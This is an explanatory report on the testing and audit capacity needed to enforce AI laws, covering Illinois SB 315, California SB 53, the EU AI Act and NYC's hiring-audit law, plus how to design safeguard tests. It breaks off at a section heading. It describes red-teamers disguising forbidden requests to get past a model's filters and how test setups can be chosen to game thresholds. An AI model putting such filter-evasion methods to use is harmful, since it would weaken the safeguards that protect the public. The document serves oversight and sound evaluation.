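# The Testing and Auditing Capacity Needed to Enforce AI Rules

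## What AI rules demand and why they depend on measurement

Since 2023, governments have passed several laws on the safety and transparency of advanced AI. These laws can be enforced only if someone can find out whether a company has broken them. That is often hard because it requires knowing what a model can do and how carefully the company has tested it, and few people outside the company can tell either.

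On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), this made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. From 1 January 2028, each large company covered by the Act must hire an outside party every year to check its compliance, so there must be auditors capable of doing this by then.

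Part of that job is clerical, such as confirming that a company has put a document on its website and that the document covers the ten topics on the state's list. But the company must also follow the document, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. To judge whether "this model poses little risk" is false, an auditor needs independent evidence about the risk, which comes from testing the model or closely examining tests that someone else has run.

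### Evaluations, audits and the models they concern

An *evaluation* is a planned test or measurement of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its maker has prevented it from doing. An *audit* is a check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the auditor has examined. Either can happen without the other. A laboratory can measure how well a model finds security holes in software without comparing the result with a standard, and an auditor can review a company's incident log without testing a model. An *evaluator* is any person or body that does either, whether a government institute, a commercial firm, a non-profit or a team inside the company. The *developer* is the company that trains the model and is responsible for it under the rule in question.

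*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it can be counted. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

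At present, though, the developer does the counting. California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instructs the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". So the measurement problem begins with deciding who the law covers, before any duty applies.

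A *safety framework* is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks (the state laws use the term "frontier AI framework"). A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model causing harm, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on who may use it. The state frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Because states cannot wait for such an incident to check whether the developer was careful, the evidence has to come from tests and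 records made beforehand.

### The chain from duty to action

An enforceable rule needs a duty, a claim specific enough to check, a measurement relevant to that claim, a finding, and an authority that can act on it.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework that, if a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it will release the model only with a filter that blocks requests for that help. The Illinois Act creates the duty by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The claim is that this model's filter works. To measure that, an evaluator might send several thousand disguised requests and count how many get through. The finding is a written judgement on whether that count is compatible with the developer's commitment. The state's Attorney General, the only person who can sue under the Act, then decides whether to do so.

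Any of these links can break. If there is no duty, a developer that quietly removes its filter has broken no law. A framework that promises only to "take biological risk seriously" gives the evaluator nothing to test. Where no sound test exists, the state has little more than the developer's word. Test scores can also go unused because nobody was responsible for deciding whether they amount to a breach. Even an acknowledged breach will go without remedy if the people who know about it have no power to act.

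The EU had that last gap for a year. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). On that date it gained powers that follow the later links of the chain fairly closely. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

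A strong step in enforcement does little to make up for a weak one. A large fine, for example, does not deter a company if nobody can detect its breach. Handoffs between steps matter too. In Illinois, the audit report goes first to the developer, which must within 30 days publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to meet other legal obligations, and must describe and justify what it removes. These grounds are reasonable enough, but the officials who might act on the findings still start from a version edited by the company under audit.

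### Safety, transparency and accountability duties

The duties in these laws fall into three kinds, and they call for different evidence.

A safety duty obliges a company to limit a risk. The EU AI Act imposes one on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the EU's counterpart to frontier models), who must assess and mitigate that risk. Checking compliance means measuring how dangerous the model is with its safeguards in place. This is the most demanding kind of measurement, and its methods are the least settled.

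A transparency duty requires a company to publish certain information, and that information must be true. SB 53 requires a large developer to release, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An investigator can easily confirm that the summary exists, but checking its accuracy requires examining the company's internal records and sometimes the model. The state laws also excuse a false statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so an investigator may have to show what the company knew when it made the statement.

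Accountability duties require a company to keep records, submit to audits or answer for harm, and the Illinois audit is the clearest example. They are the easiest duties to check, at least superficially, because it is simple to confirm whether an audit took place. But their value depends on the other two kinds of duty. An auditor who cannot test the developer's safety claims can confirm that the paperwork is in order but will have trouble establishing more than that.

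Safety duties make up less of the American legislation than one might expect. Each of the three state laws requires a large developer to write a framework, with thresholds it chooses itself, and then to comply with it. None sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. The safety duty is real, but the developer writes most of its content. This spared legislators from settling technical thresholds that might be out of date within a year, but it also means that a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

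### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must show | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of these models, with extra duties where there is systemic risk | Technical documentation; for systemic risk, assessment and mitigation | The Commission's AI Office, which can appoint independent experts | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |
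| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly companies that supply systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | Conformity with legal requirements before sale | The supplier or an outside body, depending on the system | Originally August 2026; proposed delay to as late as December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; no mandatory outside audit | 1 January 2026 |
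| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | An office in the Department of Financial Services; no mandatory outside audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much the same as New York, plus an annual audit | Independent auditor, emergency management agency, Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
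| California SB 813 | Bodies seeking designation as verifiers | Expertise in assessing AI risks | Government Operations Agency | Agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Independence, transparency and integrity | State registry | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Public services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | 15 August 2023 |
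| White House accord (voluntary) | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Internal controls on model safety | An external auditor that each company hires; a board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |

California's law on developers was the first of the three state laws, and New York's and Illinois's copy most of its definitions. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as the start of 2026. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's law, although some legal summaries still give different ones (Levi and colleagues mention 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs). The deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident differ more, at 15 days in California and 72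 hours in the other two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result of the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. If that is right, Illinois's audit requirement will in effect cover the whole American frontier industry, although neither California nor New York requires an audit.

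On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the supply of AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state may designate to assess AI systems and models. In the summary of the enacted bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the new duties fall only on the state agency and the IVOs, not on developers. The agency has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins, to set up the system. Illinois also does not require its auditors to hold a Californian designation, so some of the first mandatory audits may well go to firms whose competence no public body has examined.

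In Europe, missing capacity has held back the rule itself. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus amendments, to delay them until as late as December 2027. The length of the delay would depend on whether technical standards and the infrastructure for conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale) were ready. The proposal was still in negotiation when Christoph wrote in May 2026. It did not change the August 2026 date for the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Tying the delay to readiness implies that a duty is of limited use until someone can assess compliance with it.

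China's Interim Measures for generative AI require an early security assessment from companies offering the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. These companies must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The assessments give a lot of weight to politically forbidden content, so they are a poor guide to testing for catastrophic risk, but they show that a government can make testing a routine condition of offering an AI service.

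At the federal level, the United States has chosen an agreement with companies over a statute. The White House unveiled the accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

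The accord's four commitments had no deadlines at first. In early December, the six signatories agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

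The accord's deadline for the largest American developers to hire an auditor comes a year before Illinois can require one, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The auditor will also arrive a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, so at first there may be little to audit against. The accord is unlikely to count as compliance in Illinois, because the state will accept a federal substitute for its own rules only if that substitute is a law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits at least as strict. The early start could still be useful as practice, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one.

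## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be checked

Legislators write duties in general terms, but an evaluator needs a statement about a particular system that evidence could disprove. Turning the duty into such a statement takes six steps.

1. Quote the duty in the statute's own words. A paraphrase tends to lose qualifiers such as "material" or "reasonable", and a case may turn on them.
2. Name the system and the setting. A model that a company offers to the public with filters on is a different test subject from the same model running inside the company with the filters off.
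3. Write the claim that would be true if the company had met the duty.
4. Choose the evidence, meaning the records, tests or interviews that would look different if the claim were false.
5. Set the pass mark, preferably before anyone has seen the results.
6. Decide who bears the burden when evidence is missing. If a company has lost its test logs, the evaluator can presume that the tests took place or that they did not, and this choice may settle the outcome.

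### The Illinois audit duty, step by step

A single subsection of Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries sent to the state about risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor who checks only what the text requires could therefore give a clean report to a developer that had hidden an incident from the state, unless the developer had also promised in its framework to report it.

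The systems in question are all of the developer's frontier models, including any it uses only internally, so an auditor needs to look beyond released products.

The auditor has to take the claim from the developer's framework. Suppose the developer promises there to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to have a senior executive review the results before release. The claim might then be: "For every frontier model released in 2028, the developer completed these tests, and the executive reviewed the results, before the release date." Dated test logs, the report the executive received and interviews with the staff who ran the tests could all show this to be false. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work.

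The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to implement the framework and given them enough authority to do so. The rest of the report helps readers judge the auditor. It must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methodology and the kind of information they reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

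Deciding how much compliance is enough is harder, because the Act does not define "substantially" or "material". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that it does not define "internal controls" either. If a developer ran 19 of the 20 tests it had promised, whether it substantially complied presumably depends on which test it skipped, but the Act gives no way to decide.

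The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, this phrase refers to an actual body of rules on how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence and word an opinion. Financial auditors also have accounting rules, which define a correct set of accounts. Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent of either. AI auditors can borrow many of the financial rules on procedure, since sampling records and documenting work are much the same in any field, but those rules don't cover how thorough a biological-weapons test has to be. Until someone writes standards for frontier AI, two competent auditors could examine the same records, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the Act. For now, the best an auditor can do is write down its criteria before opening the records and include them in the methodology, where others can criticise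 them.

The Act also does not specify what an auditor should conclude from missing records. In court, the Attorney General would normally have to prove a breach, so gaps in the evidence would help the developer. An auditor could instead report any undocumented test as a deviation. This seems the better default, because only the developer controls whether the records exist.

### Following a framework and being safe

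Even a careful audit of this kind doesn't establish whether the developer's models are safe. Two developers could have equally dangerous models, each able to give an untrained person significant but incomplete help with a biological weapon. One has promised to withhold any model that gives significant help, while the other has promised only to "consider further safeguards" for a model that could guide someone through the whole process. If both release their models, the first has broken its framework and faces a civil penalty, but the second has complied and gets a clean report. A developer can also break its framework by skipping a promised sign-off on a model that turns out to be harmless.

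The Act provides some protection against this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot quietly weaken its promises. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies however modest the framework is. But a finding that a developer followed its own framework is at most weak evidence that its models are safe, and auditors should make that clear in their reports.

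### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City required AI audits well before Illinois did, in a different field and with a much more exact measurement. Its Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two rounds of rule-making and delayed the law twice before it took effect in July 2023. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. An independent auditor must carry out the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website.

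The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

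US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination, but a ratio of 0.70 would normally attract attention. Local Law 144 specifies the metric but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes 0.70 has complied as fully as one that publishes 1.00. The hope was that job seekers would use the figures to avoid biased tools, and that employers would choose fairer ones as a result.

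The law also left employers to judge whether it covered them. Under the city's test, as described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that weighs a software score and an interview equally is therefore exempt, but it would be covered if it gave the score slightly more weight, and an outsider has no way of telling which it does.

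### What happened in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) investigated how many employers were complying a few months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audit reports and notices. The 391 employers were mainly firms that recruit Cornell University students, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

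The researchers could not confirm that this was widespread disobedience, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an investigator can count the companies that comply but cannot identify any that do not.

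The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a published ratio of 0.70 is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination, and such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines.

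Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation, as the law allows.

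Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio would move if all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose the tool also processed 40 people of unknown sex, all of them women. If it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 35 / 140 = 0.25 and their impact ratio 0.50. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 75 / 140 = 0.54 and the ratio 1.07. So the true ratio behind the reported 0.70 could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.07. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed their missing data could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Local Law 144 requires an auditor to report how many people it left out but attaches no consequence to that number, however large, so in effect job applicants bear the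 risk that the missing data hide a low ratio.

The city's own checks added little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one test caller got the advice to complain to the employer. (They work for DCI Consulting, which itself carries out these bias audits.)

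The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither when judging potential violations. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so even a flawless review would have missed employers that had posted nothing.

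The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and more use of technical experts. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the recommendations it accepted, because applicants rejected by a tool they don't know about have little reason to complain.

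The department has since gained money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought an enforcement-minded approach from the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). But the department is responsible for all consumer and worker protection, and in August 2026 *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement of Local Law 144 for low risk. More inspectors will not fix the definition or the missing pass mark, which are problems for the legislature. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144.

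### Precise rules and broad ones

A precise rule like Local Law 144 is easy to check. An inspector can verify an impact ratio by dividing two numbers, such as 0.35 by 0.50, without a theory of fairness. But a company can satisfy a precise rule with a worthless audit. The city allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit contains the required table of impact ratios, but readers can learn nothing about the tool from it.

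Auditors also calculated the metric inconsistently, because they disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group. As a result, 54% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio above 1. By definition this should not happen, since the comparison is always with the group with the highest rate.

Illinois took the opposite approach to hiring tools in an amendment to its Human Rights Act, separate from SB 315 and in force since January 2026. Cunningham and Witt explain that under the amendment, an employer commits a civil rights violation by using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected class. An employer cannot escape the rule by giving the software slightly less weight, and the rule will also cover tools not yet invented. But a violation is much harder to prove, because a rejected applicant would need to know how the tool treated everyone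 else, and the amendment requires no audit that would produce those figures.

The same amendment includes one precise rule, a ban on using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An investigator with access to the software could check compliance in an afternoon. But a developer could quickly get around the ban by using another variable that tracks where people live.

Connecticut has tried something in between. From October 2027, its employers must notify people about hiring tools but need not commission bias audits. But courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to choose a test that would persuade a judge, whereas a fixed formula mainly gives them a reason to choose the cheapest test that satisfies it.

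Precise thresholds for frontier models would soon be out of date, so a broad duty is the better choice if someone turns it into precise claims and revises them regularly. Under SB 315, the developer does most of this work, and the auditor has to use whatever the developer has written.

### The case for continuing evaluation

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that lawmakers and engineers have both accepted evaluations that are too limited. Benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits can describe a system, but none of them shows what difference it makes once people use it. The paper argues for evaluation that has a basis in law, continues after deployment and, where the stakes are high, includes a control group.

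A trial of a generative AI assistant for staff handling unemployment benefits in Colorado illustrates the point. The staff liked the assistant, and their work compared well with their past performance. But when the researchers compared them with a control group, they found that the assistant had not saved any time, which a survey of users would not have revealed.

Much of the legal authority already exists, at least for the US federal government. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report on them, the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations, and procurement rules let them test what they buy. Ho and colleagues say this has worked badly, with agencies learning to set goals they were sure to meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo had beaten every target,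 including those for uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none of the targets covered accuracy or false alarms. Ho and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs independence and adequate funding as well as a mandate.

Local Law 144 supports part of this argument. An impact ratio of 0.70 looks bad, but the software is an improvement if human recruiters at the same firm would have produced 0.60. The audit the law requires cannot show this, but a trial that sent a random half of applications to human screeners could.

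A better evaluation would not have affected employers who decided that the law did not cover them, and a more expensive one would have given them a stronger reason to decide that. The federal examples have the same weakness, because the Evidence Act lets agencies choose what to evaluate. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan included none of them. So in addition to independence and funding, enforcement requires someone other than the regulated organisation to decide what the rule covers.

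The Illinois audit is vulnerable to the other federal failure, in which organisations pass tests they have set for themselves. A developer could meet every threshold in its framework but, like Homeland Security, have no threshold for what matters most. The audit is also annual, while developers release models more often, so an auditor may spend weeks on a model the company has already replaced. Summaries of risk from internal use provide some continuing oversight. They are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

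Control groups are less useful for catastrophic risk than for hiring or benefits. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and compare how well they do on a harmless laboratory task, but they cannot run a trial to see whether a model causes more attacks. Most of the evidence will have to come from tests before release and from records of how the company made its decisions.

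The most useful idea for Illinois may come from federal procurement law, which requires contractors to keep evidence that their products meet the contract's quality requirements and to hand it over on request. A frontier developer could make the same commitment in its framework. Because SB 315 penalises a developer for failing to comply with its own framework, a missing test log would then be a breach in itself, and the Attorney General would not have to prove what the log contained. Few developers are likely to make this commitment voluntarily, so the legislature would probably have to require it.

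## Designing a test whose result can support a legal decision

Once a duty has been turned into a checkable claim, someone has to choose a test that could show that the claim is false. The developer in the earlier example promises to release a model capable of helping with biological weapons only behind a working filter. That promise raises separate questions about how much the model could help an untrained person, how reliably the filter blocks requests for that help, and whether the company checked both before release. No single test answers all of them. The model's score on biology questions doesn't show whether the filter works, and neither do the company's records, even if they are perfect.

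### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is an automated question set. Software sends the model hundreds or thousands of questions and scores the replies against an answer key or has a second language model score them using a marking guide. This method suits claims about knowledge, such as whether a model can spot the error in a laboratory procedure, and evaluators can easily repeat it on a new version of the model. But a high score does not show that the model could carry out a task, or that a person could do so with its help.

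Claims about what a model can do by itself, such as breaking into a computer network, should be tested with agent tasks. The evaluator gives the model a goal and some tools, and the model works towards the goal over many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine, so a program can check whether it succeeded. In the exercises that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in September 2026, a single attempt lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and few evaluators will run hundreds of attempts that long.

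To find out whether a filter works, an evaluator needs people who try to defeat it. Expert *red-teamers* disguise forbidden requests, see what gets through and adjust their approach. One success disproves a claim that the filter blocks every such request. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access to the system, so their report has to describe all three.

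Whether a model makes untrained people more dangerous depends partly on the people, so the best evidence comes from a randomised trial on a harmless task, in which the control group has only internet search. Such trials need many volunteers. If 20% of people succeed without the model, researchers need about 138 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the usual 5% significance level.

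Some claims concern only the company's conduct, such as whether it ran the promised tests before release. Testing the model cannot settle these claims. They require a review of records and procedures, which makes up much of the Illinois audit.

Official guidance is most detailed for automated question sets, the cheapest of these instruments, and least detailed for the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out good practice for outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It does not cover safeguard red-teaming, agent tasks or human trials, though it points to other people's work on some of these. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced similar draft guidance on automated benchmarks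 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). The guidance is voluntary, and NIST expects guidelines on other kinds of evaluation to follow.

### Elicitation, and why the setup decides the score

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, time and computing power. An evaluator who sends one badly worded prompt and gets a poor answer learns little about the model's abilities.

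Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a test's setup matters. The benchmark is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% in November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model got this score on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard one.

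The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions used with an earlier model, which scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that without these features, a still earlier model had to work out each game afresh after every move and lost access to its oldest moves as the record grew. Turning both features on raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

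If a rule depends on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, a regulator should use GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100%. OpenAI uses the same two features in its own products, so someone misusing the model could have them too, and a developer that reported only the standard score of 70.3% would understate what its customers can get from the model. For comparing companies, the standard score is fairer because every model works through the same interface. The choice of score can change the ranking. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra on the standard harness, while Astra leads in ARC Prize's results table, which lists its adapted score.

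Puzzle-game scores are not evidence of danger, but suppose a safety framework set a threshold of 80% on a test of hacking ability, and a model's scores on that test differed between setups by as much as its puzzle-game scores did. The developer would be over the threshold on one setup and under it on the other, so anyone free to choose the setup after seeing the scores could choose the legal outcome. Which score a developer prefers also depends on what the score is for. OpenAI promoted the 99.9% figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, whereas a company facing a safety threshold would prefer the lower number.

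The evaluator should therefore write down the setup before testing: the exact model, the tools, whether safeguards are on, how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, and how to score them. On the standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed.

The Network's guidance has evaluators split the test questions so that they can try things until something works, as elicitation requires, and still fix everything before the final run. An evaluator experiments freely on two to five questions, refines the setup on a separate tuning set, then freezes it and runs the remaining questions, which nobody has looked at during tuning. The Network calls failing to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because a model's score on the questions used for tuning will overstate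 what it can do on others.

If someone later discovers a setup that makes the model much more capable, the regulator should still consider it, even though it was not in the plan. The evaluator can report it as a new finding about risk, separately from the planned result.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a rule requires a safeguard to fail in under 1% of attempts. An evaluator sends *n* forbidden requests, drawn independently from an agreed population of requests, and the safeguard blocks them all. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of blocking all *n* would be 0.99^*n*. The evaluator wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that a safeguard at the legal limit would rarely pass by luck. Solving 0.99^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the test needs 299 attempts. More generally, if *n* independent attempts produce no failures, the evaluator can be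 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

This test guards against passing a safeguard that breaks the rule, but it often fails safeguards that comply. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rule's limit, has a 0.995^299 chance of blocking all 299 requests. That is about 22%, so the safeguard would fail the test about 78% of the time.

Testing a larger sample and allowing some failures reduces this second error. The table shows the most failures a test can allow while still passing a safeguard at the 1% limit no more than 5% of the time.

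| Independent attempts | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3.5% | 92% |

A test with ten times as many attempts is about as likely to fail a bad safeguard and far less likely to fail a good one. Since the benefit goes mainly to compliant developers, a regulator could set a minimum of 299 attempts and let a developer pay for a larger test. But the developer would have to choose the size before the first attempt. Otherwise it could keep adding attempts until the running total happened to pass.

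Retesting causes a similar problem. A safeguard at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-attempt test in a single try, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. If the developer is allowed to report only its best run, a pass no longer gives 95% confidence. The Network recommends *preregistration*, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. For a legal test, the record should also list every run started, including abandoned ones.

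Failing the test also doesn't prove a breach. If three of 299 requests get through, the best estimate of the failure rate is almost exactly 1%, but the evidence is compatible with rates well above or below the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is too high would take at least seven failures. Zero failures therefore support a finding of compliance, seven or more support a finding of breach, and one to six are inconclusive. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get an inconclusive result about 78% of the time. With 3,000 requests, the inconclusive range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3% of requests (21 to 39 failures), compared with 0.3% to 2.0% for 299 requests.

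The legal outcome of a test can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Three failures in 299 attempts are too many if the developer must show before release that its safeguard meets the limit, but too few if the Attorney General must prove a violation afterwards. A rule that specifies "under 1%" without assigning the burden leaves most results of a small test open to dispute.

The final attempts also have to use requests that were not used for tuning. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. On that split, an evaluator who needs 299 requests for the reported result must begin with 1,000 to 1,500. The Network notes that large collections need a smaller share for tuning, but writing good test requests can still cost several times as much as writing the reported sample alone.

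### Repeating the same prompt

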